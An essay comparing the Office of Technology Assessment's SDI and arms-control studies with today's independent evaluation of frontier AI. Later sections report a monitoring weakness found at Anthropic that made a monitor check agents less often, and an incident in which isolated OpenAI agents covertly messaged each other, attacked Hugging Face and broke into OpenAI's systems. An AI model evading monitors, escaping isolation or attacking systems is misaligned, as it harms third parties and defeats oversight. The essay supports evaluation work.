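# The Office of Technology Assessment's Missile Defense and Arms Control Studies as Precedents for Independent AI Risk Assessment

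## The Office of Technology Assessment and today's AI evaluators

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that studied new technologies for congressional committees. It began work in 1974, and Congress closed it in 1995. Most of its work dealt with subjects other than weapons, such as acid rain, hazardous waste, genetic testing of workers and Medicare payments, but between 1977 and 1993 it also published about ten studies of nuclear weapons, missile defense and arms control. In several of these, its analysts had to judge a system whose details were secret, whose builders badly wanted it approved, and which nobody could test in the war it was meant for. People outside the AI companies now face similar difficulties when they try to assess how dangerous the newest AI models are. OTA's studies, and the disputes over them, are therefore a possible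 precedent for independent assessment of AI risk.

### What OTA was and whom it served

Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972, after members had complained for almost a decade that they could not check what the executive branch told them about technology. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, records some of these complaints. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees too often took their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher told his colleagues that the agencies' experts left them "constantly outmanned and outgunned." He pointed out that many proposals for new technology came from the executive agencies, and that agency staff testified even about those that did not.

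The new office answered to a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the Senate and the House with each Congress. The Board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. Congress gave the Board power to subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and required executive departments to give OTA information on request. But it forbade OTA to run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so OTA's analysts could read, interview, calculate and hire contractors but could not run their own experiments on a laser or a rocket.

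OTA worked for committees rather than individual members. A committee chair could request a full assessment independently or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the Board. The reports set out options with the arguments for and against each, but deliberately made no recommendations, because a recommendation would have put OTA on one side of the votes its readers were about to cast.

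The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency. Congress capped its staff at 143 employees from fiscal year 1985, and an OTA brochure from about 1986 puts the number of permanent professionals at 100 to 110. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984) gives budget figures of $14.84 million for fiscal year 1984 and $15.55 million for 1985. Michael Warner wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wanted Congress to investigate OTA for bias, but his budget figures seem reliable because he took them largely from OTA's own request for funds. He put OTA's output at 15 to 20 full reports a year, each 200 to 300 pages long, taking one to two years and costing $500,000 on average. This is consistent with OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1986), which lists 17 assessments for fiscal year 1985. At Warner's average, those would cost $8.5 million,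 or a little over half of that year's budget.

### How a full assessment ran

An assessment formally began when a committee requested it, but OTA's staff had usually been talking to the committee's staff for some time by then. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was constantly lobbying legislators to ask for studies. Congress sometimes required a study by law, as it did with the 1988 study of missile defense. The appropriations law called for a classified report and an unclassified version on whether the system was feasible and whether it could survive a direct attack. The accompanying conference report added a question about software.

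Before the director took a proposal to the Board, OTA's staff checked whether they had the people and money for the study and whether it had broad, bipartisan interest. The Board's criteria for approval were a national issue with real policy options, a technology whose effects would be significant, near-term and perhaps irreversible, and some reason to think OTA could contribute something others could not. Warner reported that the Board seldom questioned proposals at length. Its meetings averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved the director's requests by acclamation because aides had already done the bargaining.

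A project team then took over, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, though the big defense studies had larger teams. The team wrote the report and contracted out parts of the analysis. It also held workshops on narrow questions. For the 1988 study, OTA held two in January 1987, one on how the Soviet Union might respond to an American missile defense and one on the software.

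Each major study had an advisory panel, usually of 12 to 20 people, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA filled these panels with interested parties as well as neutral experts. The panel for OTA's *SDI* (1988) had 18 members. They included executives of the defense contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and academics who worked on physics, computing and Soviet military policy. The chief scientist of the Pentagon office in charge of the program attended as an invited observer. According to OTA's own account, *The Assessment Process*, the agency made no attempt to bring a panel to agreement and actively sought a wide range of views. It kept sole responsibility for the conclusions. (The National Academies, the other obvious place for Congress to send a technical question,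 generally convene experts in order to get a consensus recommendation out of them.)

The draft then went to outside reviewers, as many as 75 to 100 by Warner's count, including the government agencies concerned and private parties with a stake. The project team had a lot of discretion over which criticisms to accept, but the director and the Board could see how the team had responded. The draft went to the director with a memo listing the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's answers, and the same memo went to the Board with the report. Unless a majority of Board members objected within about two weeks, OTA sent the report to the committees that had asked for it and summaries to every member of Congress, and then released it to the public.

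OTA could publish background papers, which supplemented the full assessments or dealt with questions of less immediate interest, without the Board's approval. The director could also spend up to $30,000 on a study without asking the Board. The 1984 background paper on directed-energy weapons cost $29,700 and caused the worst political trouble of any of the strategic studies.

### The strategic studies

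OTA's International Security and Commerce Program, which Peter Sharfman ran for much of this period, produced the best-known of these reports. The main ones were:

- 1977, *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards*: how more countries, or terrorists, might get nuclear weapons, and how far safeguards could stop them.
- 1979, *The Effects of Nuclear War*: what attacks of various sizes would do to American and Soviet society.
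- 1981, *MX Missile Basing*: where to put a new land-based missile so that a Soviet first strike could not destroy it.
- 1984, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*: a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on lasers and other beam weapons in orbit.
- 1985, OTA's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985): the case for and against such defenses, and the state of the technology.
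- 1985, *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control*: a companion report on threats to satellites and possible agreements to limit them.
- 1988, *SDI*: a closer look at the feasibility, survivability and software of the planned system.
- 1988, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*: whether seismometers could catch a hidden underground test.
- 1990, *Verification Technologies*: ways to monitor START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces.
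- 1993, *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*: the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the Cold War.

The missile defense studies quickly found readers. Representative Morris Udall, then vice chairman of the Board, wrote in the annual report for 1985 that both sides of the debate had used them extensively. Udall was speaking up for an agency he helped oversee, but the reports were certainly hard to avoid in that debate.

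### Ballistic missile defense and SDI

A long-range ballistic missile is under power only for the first few minutes of a flight of about half an hour, and a defender can try to stop it in any of four phases. In the boost phase, the rocket is still gathering speed. Its flame is easy to see and one hit destroys every warhead aboard, but the defender needs weapons that can reach it over enemy territory within minutes, which in practice meant weapons in space. In the short post-boost phase, the upper stage releases the warheads. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space, perhaps among many decoys that look like them. In the reentry or terminal phase, the air strips away the lighter decoys, but the defender has very little time left. Most of the ambitious schemes put a layer of defense in each phase, so that later layers could catch what earlier ones missed.

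In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." In 1984 the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research program known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or to its critics as Star Wars. The program's goals were more modest than the speech seemed to promise. OTA concluded in 1985 that they did not appear to include protecting the population against a Soviet Union determined to overcome the defenses. Officials described a plan to research defenses that would cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat them, and to decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them. They hoped that negotiations with the Soviet Union would then lead both sides to introduce defenses while reducing offensive weapons. Much of this would have required changing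 or leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed the two countries to study such systems in the laboratory but barred them from developing, testing or deploying most of the advanced ones.

By 1988 SDIO wanted to deploy the system in three phases, and OTA's report of that year describes each.

Phase one, proposed for the mid to late 1990s, would have used small satellites that acted as missiles and rammed rising rockets, together with ground-based rockets aimed at warheads before they reentered the atmosphere. Its modest purpose was to make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out. Phase two was meant to deny the Soviet Union the ability to destroy many military targets. It required a way to tell warheads from decoys, which OTA projected for between 2000 and 2010 if the research went well. Phase three was supposed to "eliminate the threat posed by nuclear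 ballistic missiles" using directed-energy weapons such as lasers, perhaps between 2005 and 2015. SDIO was still changing the makeup and timing of all three phases while OTA wrote, so OTA was assessing an unsettled plan as well as hardware that mostly did not exist.

### Who evaluates frontier AI from outside

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. These developers test their own models and publish some of the results in system cards. Some now also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose and why. Outside evaluators are people and organizations not employed by the developer who check such claims or make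 their own measurements.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted only a small number of specialized private groups and government agencies that evaluate AI. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own, and it also reviews developers' safety arguments. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior in models, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Irregular works on hacking. Others, including Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Haize Labs, specialize in trying to break the safeguards developers put on their models. Government evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

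The basic tool of all these groups is the model evaluation. An evaluator starts with a concern, such as that a model could help an attacker break into a company's network. The evaluator then builds tasks that stand in for that ability, such as breaking into practice computers with known weaknesses, and gives them to the model, often with the tools a real user would have. The evaluator scores the model's attempts by a set rule and compares the result with a human's performance, an earlier model's, or a threshold the developer has promised to respect. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring are fixed so that anyone can run it on any model. In red-teaming, testers instead improvise, looking for whatever makes the model misbehave.

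Evaluators also distinguish capability, what a model can do if someone tries hard to get it to, from propensity, what it tends to do. A propensity evaluation might test whether a model deceives its user when a lie would help it finish a task. In both kinds of evaluation, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. If testers see a model write working attack code, they know it can. If they don't, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked badly or run out of time. Brundage and colleagues reported that outside assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks and that developers often squeezed them into days.

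Auditors are a newer and less settled group. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming a particular claim, evaluation as measuring or analyzing a system or the organization that runs it, and assessment as covering both. A frontier AI audit would be an especially thorough assessment of a company's systems and practices, against agreed standards and with deep access to non-public information. They judged that auditing in this sense did not yet exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Since then, a few evaluators have also worked inside a developer with access close to an employee's, in what is called an embedded assessment. Agreed standards are less developed than access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and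 colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and suit single-purpose systems, and that scientists have no stable consensus to replace them.

Brundage runs an institute that promotes auditing, and several of his coauthors work for METR or Apollo Research, so they have a stake in arguing for more outside assessment. Their description of current practice is easier to trust because much of it is unflattering to their own field.

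### What the two settings share

Brundage and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in food and product safety, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break into a computer system) and financial auditing. Their list does not include OTA. The parallel with OTA's weapons studies is an inference from the two sets of documents, and it depends on three conditions.

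OTA had to deal with secrecy, as AI evaluators do now. Much of what it needed to know about SDI was classified, which is why Congress ordered the 1988 study in two versions. AI developers keep secrets mainly for commercial reasons, but also because some details would help a thief or an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should stay confidential. As of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's training data or internal workings, and most had only the access any customer has.

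Each assessment also involves a sponsor, the body that builds or promotes the system, and the sponsor has a large stake in the findings. For SDI the sponsor was the Defense Department. SDIO's budget and existence depended on the program, the President had publicly backed it, and when OTA listed the technical problems still open in 1988, SDIO replied that enough resources would solve them. An AI developer is in a similar position when it must decide whether its own product is too risky to release while competitors are releasing theirs. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. In both cases the sponsor also knows the most about the system, so an assessor can't rely only on neutral sources.

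The remaining condition is the lack of a realistic test. Engineers could fire an interceptor at a target or simulate a battle on a computer, but only a massed Soviet attack would have shown whether the whole defense worked, and it would have had to work the first time. For this reason, OTA singled out the software as a formidable challenge in its foreword. AI models are much easier to try out, and millions of people use them every day. But the situations that worry evaluators most are harder to arrange, because a responsible tester will not give a model real access to something important and a real chance to do serious damage. Evaluators therefore use stand-ins for these situations, and according to Brundage and colleagues, they mostly look for harm that shows up in a single use of a system rather than over weeks of real-world work.

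## Getting access to secret information

OTA's analysts could not judge SDI from public documents alone, because the Defense and Energy Departments kept much of the program classified. The analysts gained access to the secret parts in several ways: Congress required one of the studies by law, the government gave them security clearances, the weapons laboratories briefed them, and people who worked on SDI answered their questions.

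### How OTA's analysts saw inside SDI

Public Law 99-190, the law that called for the 1988 study, required a classified report as well as a public one, so the Defense Department could hardly treat OTA's questions as optional. In principle, OTA could also fall back on its Board's subpoena power. But in the acknowledgments of its SDI reports, OTA thanked agencies and contractors for their generosity and cooperation, which suggests it mostly got what it needed by asking.

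Even for a study ordered by Congress, an analyst needs a security clearance to see secret information, which the government grants after a background check. According to Warner, Ashton Carter, who wrote the 1984 background paper on beam weapons, and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's security program, both held clearances that let them attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. No congressman's personal aides and only a handful of committee staff had clearances that high. Warner had a motive to stress how much OTA's people saw, because he was arguing that OTA had endangered national security. But Carter also wrote in that paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), that he had "full access to classified information" and to studies done for the executive branch.

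In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. Staff briefed him on Excalibur, a laser that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays. He also thanked officials at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Army's missile defense command, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the office of the Secretary of Defense and the CIA. The individuals he thanked include Thomas Weaver, presumably the man who led Livermore's X-ray laser program, and physicists who had no part in running it, such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin.

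After seeing the classified material, Carter decided that he could leave most of it out. He thought an unclassified paper could give a fully adequate picture, partly because the weapons depended on well-known physics and partly because they were at such an early stage that classified details made little difference. Even for the X-ray laser, whose wavelength and projected power were secret, he could calculate an upper limit on performance. His access was still useful because it let him rebut claims that classified results contradicted his calculations. A physicist without a clearance could have done similar calculations, but could not have rebutted such claims from knowledge of the classified work, which Carter had gained at Livermore.

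OTA's analysts had found it hard to go into technical detail in 1985 because the program was new and SDIO had no specific system design. By the time of the 1988 study, SDIO had produced one. For that study, OTA listed more than 30 organizations that let their employees spend time with its project staff, including SDIO itself, the weapons laboratories, several Army, Navy and Air Force commands, and contractors such as Boeing, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Rockwell and TRW. Four of the 18 advisory panel members had already helped Carter with his paper, so OTA was partly relying on earlier contacts.

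SDIO's chief scientist sat on the panel as an observer, which gave OTA a senior person to question and SDIO early warning of the criticisms. The two organizations had other ties. O'Dean Judd joined the panel from Los Alamos and had himself become SDIO's chief scientist by the time the report came out. SDIO also commented on the final drafts and supplied new information.

OTA reported that SDIO and its contractors had made no serious study of what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both had comparable missile defenses in space. In that situation, each side might gain by shooting first at the other's satellites. OTA would have found it very hard to reach this finding without access to secret information, because someone with only public documents could tell that no such study had been published, but not whether one had been done.

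OTA chose not to seek out or report the official judgments of the US intelligence agencies on what countermeasures the Soviet Union would or could take. Instead, it consulted a variety of experts on Soviet military research and separately examined which countermeasures were technically feasible. Intelligence officials did take part as individuals. The January 1987 workshop on Soviet responses included an assistant national intelligence officer from the CIA and two people from the State Department's intelligence bureau. OTA's preface gave no reason for the choice, but OTA probably wanted to avoid resting its conclusions on estimates that it could neither check nor publish. As a result, it could describe what Soviet engineers might be able to build but could offer no official view of what Soviet leaders intended, and it warned readers not to take anything in the report as an intelligence judgment.

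### The X-ray laser dispute

Two months after Carter visited Livermore, a senior figure at the laboratory wrote to the White House about the same laser. A colleague who ran the program thought the letter was misleading. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a declassified version of a briefing for Representative George Brown, gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs for Congress.

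Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found Livermore, wrote the letter. On December 22, 1983, he told George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, that three quantities measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the program, drafted a correction. He wanted to change Teller's phrase to "solid qualitative agreement," meaning a looser match, and to explain that the laser was not ready for engineering and that nobody had established a military use for it. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the correction, and Woodruff did not. Batzel later told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who would not misread Teller, whom everyone knew to be a "technical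 optimist."

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. By then he was mainly promoting Super-Excalibur, a design for a much brighter beam. He told Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had begun experiments on some components but had not tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted a reply telling Nitze it was "not impossible, but very unlikely" that the laboratory would ever develop a weapon close to that description. He also estimated that even the original Excalibur would need about $150 million a year for several years just to reach its brightness goal, and that a full weapon would cost several billion dollars more. Batzel again preferred that he not send it. Batzel said he had no problem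 with the technical comments but did not want Woodruff to ask Nitze for money outside the normal budget process, and suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

In April 1985 Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, briefed the CIA's director, William Casey, on the laser. Wood relied on test results that Livermore found to be incorrect and revised that summer. GAO (1986), in an earlier review, described a research program "with many unresolved issues" and reported that Livermore's scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of the data. Woodruff tried to get a meeting with Casey but failed. He resigned as associate director in October 1985.

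The quarrel became public two years later, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released a grievance letter that Woodruff had sent to the University of California, which ran Livermore for the Energy Department. In it, he accused Teller and Wood of giving top officials "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reported that an assistant to the university's president called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion," and that a university spokesman said the Energy Department had investigated and found nothing to support the charges. Woodruff dismissed that investigation as a "perfunctory look-see."

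Much of what GAO found supports Teller. Livermore's official presentations, including Woodruff's, contained statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. In January 1984, just over two weeks after his unsent letter, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a memo describing two of Teller's three quantities as "in excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's estimates of when Excalibur would reach its brightness goal generally matched Teller's, although they assumed funding that never arrived. Teller had hedged his claims about Super-Excalibur with phrases such as "considerable luck." Woodruff also had chances to raise his objections when he met Keyworth in February 1984 and when he briefed Nitze for about two hours a year later.

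Other facts in the same report support Woodruff. In his memo to Keyworth, he described only qualitative agreement on the third quantity and warned that more data and experiments were needed to judge whether a weapon was feasible. George Miller, who later took over Woodruff's job, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. In 1986 Batzel himself told a House committee that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser, though he told GAO that no data refuted it either. Nitze had Teller's claims in writing but heard Woodruff's objections only in conversation, and McFarlane and Casey never heard from Woodruff.

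GAO compared Teller's and Wood's statements with the laboratory's official statements, which it took as its standard without checking them. It did not say who was right about the physics. It also interviewed Livermore scientists who knew the program and found no general agreement among them. Most of those who gave an opinion thought that achieving Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was conceivable or not impossible, especially with considerable support. This tells us very little, because Woodruff had used almost the same words, and he and Teller disagreed about how likely the weapon was.

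The arguments continued after GAO issued its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that Energy Secretary John Herrington backed Teller and wanted the dispute "fought out inside the lab," while Woodruff defended his duty to give technical assessments regardless of who might use them. Representative Pete Stark asked GAO to retract its report as inaccurate and biased. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO refused, saying it had accurately reported what the scientists said at the time, even if some had since changed their minds. Another *National Lab Briefs* reported in 1989 that a House committee was looking into claims that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair.

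It is hard to conclude from this evidence that Teller misrepresented the laser, given what Woodruff himself had written. But settling the dispute inside the lab had already been tried, and it let the director decide which technical objections were sent out in writing, even though the lab depended on federal money. The Energy Department's own reviewers were not much more independent. One, John Foster, had helped to form Livermore and had once run it. The other, George Dacey, had been president of the Sandia laboratory, and even he conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views on paper. Carter's paper gave Congress a more cautious outside view of the same laser four months after Teller's first letter, but it did not review the letter itself. GAO did review the letters, but only years after officials had read them.

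### What AI evaluators can see

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much an outside evaluator may see. Brundage and colleagues found that they usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can do a lot to shape the timing and scope of the work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how the practice has developed since. Most of them work at GovAI, a research organization. Taking the two accounts together, the usual arrangements run roughly from shallow to deep:

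- The evaluator uses the public product. This costs the developer nothing and needs no permission, but when a model fails to do something dangerous, the evaluator often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it.
- The developer lets the evaluator query a model before release, through an interface over the internet. Most specialist evaluations have worked this way.
- The developer provides a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. METR and SecureBio have both tested such versions. They show what the model could do for someone who had found a way around the safeguards.
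- The developer shares internal documents, such as test results, incident reports and logs of what its AI agents did, or lets the evaluator interview staff.
- The developer hosts an embedded assessment, in which the evaluator can see roughly what an employee doing similar work would see.

A few evaluators can also inspect or retrain a model's internals. Developers have good reason to be careful with this kind of access, because a thief could do much more damage with it.

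Even an evaluator with deep access can't be sure that nothing has been left out. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, based on how much the evaluator must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second level, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do that. OTA's 1988 study would probably rank near the second level. Its analysts saw secret material from many sources and examined the whole program, but they could not have proved that SDIO was holding nothing back.

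### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock and colleagues identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In this pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past only some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One could make the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal agents, so that it was much less likely to check those agents. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot this weakness.

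The work at OpenAI followed an emergency in July 2026, when the company was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, once to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and once to give them a fuller set of transcripts, for a total of six days.

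These return visits were important because the investigators did not always understand the evidence they had, which included over 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. For example, the term "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly, and they took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

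The investigators could not query the unreleased model that was most involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Their datasets were also missing a small fraction of the agents' activity. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. Those limits excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents, and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published account. Because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

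METR considers this kind of inquiry only a start. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry includes tracing the behavior to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which is not much different from Carter's three days at Livermore. But Carter could take what he learned to Los Alamos, Sandia and the CIA, and discuss the physics with people who were independent of Livermore. Few people outside OpenAI could tell METR's investigators how its systems worked, so they depended more on OpenAI than Carter did on Livermore. METR did have an advantage over OTA in testing, because its employee at Anthropic could attack the monitoring systems and see what happened, whereas Congress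 had barred OTA from running its own test facilities.

An on-site evaluator may also hear about disputes like the one at Livermore. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may tell on-site evaluators more than they would report through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. They list this as a risk for developers, because trade secrets could slip out in the same conversations. Woodruff's experience suggests that this openness is also one of the best reasons to have evaluators on site.

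### Orders, laws and promises

Since these first two engagements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues propose going further than one-off visits. Evaluators would be present continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and get any information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing.

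The main objection is that evaluators could carry valuable secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest managing this risk with company-owned devices, supervision, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a rival. They point out that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly. The government had already vetted OTA's analysts by the time they arrived at a laboratory. AI evaluators have no equivalent clearance that several developers would accept, so they have to negotiate with each company separately. Standard contracts, which Charnock and colleagues also suggest, would make that easier.

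Some lawmakers and regulators have begun to require outside evaluation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. In Illinois, SB 315 would have large developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill. Such an audit is useful, but a developer could in principle pass it without the auditor forming any view of how dangerous its models are. California's SB 53 has developers regularly send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using AI inside the company, a risk that embedded evaluators are well suited to examine.

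The order behind OTA's 1988 study was much more specific. Congress chose the assessor, named the program, and set the questions, and SDIO had no say in whether the study took place. Embedded assessments of AI companies, by contrast, still depend on an invitation. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. The Defense Department had no such option. It delayed OTA's public report for months and kept three chapters out of it, but Congress had already had the full classified version since August 1987.

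## Estimating a secret system's performance from public science

The main difficulty for Carter's 1984 background paper was that the weapons did not exist, and access to secrets did not solve it. In earlier arguments over missile defense, analysts could study systems that engineers were already developing. The orbiting lasers and particle beams of 1984 were, as Carter put it, "only paper concepts." He therefore started from published physics. For each main type of weapon, he sketched a defense that might work, estimated how powerful and numerous the weapons would have to be, and examined what the Soviet Union could do to change those requirements.

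He told readers to attach no significance to the exact numbers. He also said little about how far laboratory lasers fell short of what a defense needed. Some of that information was secret, but he was more worried that a statement like "lasers must become a million times brighter" would mislead people into thinking that a bright enough laser amounted to a missile defense. Even with such a laser, designers would still have to make the whole system affordable and keep it working under attack.

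### One laser in orbit

Carter's first example was a satellite carrying a chemical laser that produces infrared light by reacting hydrogen with fluorine. He chose it because people had discussed it most, not because he thought it was the most plausible.

Even a perfect laser beam spreads. The smallest possible angle of spread, in radians, is about 1.2 times the light's wavelength divided by the diameter of the mirror that aims it. Engineers call this the diffraction limit, and no design can beat it for a given wavelength and mirror. Carter's laser had a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers (millionths of a meter) and a mirror 10 meters across, so its beam would spread by at least 0.32 millionths of a radian. Multiplying that angle by a distance of 4,000 kilometers gives a spot 1.3 meters wide.

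The laser's 20 megawatts, spread evenly over that spot, would deliver about 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimeter of the missile's skin. Carter assumed a hardness of 10 kilojoules per square centimeter, the energy the skin could absorb before the missile failed, for a solid-fueled missile designed with a little care. A kilowatt is a kilojoule per second, so the laser would have to stay on each missile for 6.6 seconds. At half the distance, the spot would have a quarter of the area, and 1.7 seconds would be enough. Carter used this shorter time, optimistically assuming that the average shot would be at 2,000 kilometers.

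He assumed that future Soviet missiles would burn for 180 seconds, like the American MX. The defense would lose about 30 of those seconds while it confirmed the attack and the missiles climbed out of the thick air, leaving 150. A laser that needed 1.7 seconds to destroy each missile could destroy about 90 in that time. The Soviet Union had 1,400 missiles, so if it launched them all at once, the United States would need about 15 lasers within range.

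But satellites can't hover over the Soviet Union. Carter needed 32 orbital positions to keep at least one satellite within 4,000 kilometers of every missile field at all times, and only about three of them would be useful at any moment. The absentee ratio is the total divided by the useful number, here 32 divided by 3, or 10.7. Multiplying 15 lasers by 10.7 gives a fleet of 160.

Most of the simplifications favored the defense. The mirror was perfect, every shot hit, and the beam moved instantly from one missile to the next.

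### How the fleet grows and shrinks

The Soviet Union would have years to respond while the United States built such a fleet, so the basic figure of 160 matters less than how it changes. Carter's estimates were:

| Change from the basic case | Lasers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Slow-burning missiles like the Soviet SS-18 | 90 |
| Twice as many missiles | 320 |
| 1,400 missiles in a single region | 500 |
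| Missiles six times as hard | 960 |
| Fast-burning missiles | 800 to 1,600 |
| Lasers 100 times as bright | 20 to 30 |

Grouping the missiles in one region hurts the defense because only one of the 32 positions would be in range, which raises the absentee ratio from 10.7 to 32. Carter thought a coat of heat-shield material would double or triple a missile's hardness. Spinning the missile would triple it again, since any one spot would face the beam only a third of the time. Together, the coating and spinning could raise the hardness to about 60 kilojoules per square centimeter, so the laser would need 10 seconds per missile instead of 1.7.

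Fast-burning missiles would make defense even harder. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25 percent less payload. Carter assumed the lasers would have 20 to 40 seconds to destroy such missiles, so the fleet would need to be 5 to 10 times larger. He seems to have compared this with a 200-second boost phase, although his main calculation used 150 seconds. Using 150 seconds gives a fleet of between 600 and 1,200, which would still be very unattractive to build.

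The last row of the table is the most favorable to SDI. An 80-megawatt laser with a 50-meter mirror has four times the power and, because the wider mirror narrows the beam, concentrates it on a spot with one twenty-fifth of the area. That makes it 100 times as bright, so a few dozen would be enough. Carter saw no fundamental reason why engineers could not build very bright chemical lasers, although this one would be about 10 million times brighter than the laser on the Air Force's flying laboratory. The diffraction limit therefore capped the performance of each laser he described, but a larger one built later might do more.

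Carter also estimated how much fuel the lasers would need. A chemical laser near its theoretical best would use more than a kilogram of chemicals for each megajoule of light. Destroying one missile with a spot two meters wide would take about 300 megajoules, so destroying 1,000 missiles would take 300,000 kilograms of chemicals. Allowing for satellites out of position, Carter put the total in orbit at perhaps 10 million kilograms, or about 670 space shuttle flights for the fuel alone. His total implies an absentee ratio of about 32, which applies to missiles in one region. If the missiles were spread across the country, a little over 200 flights would be enough.

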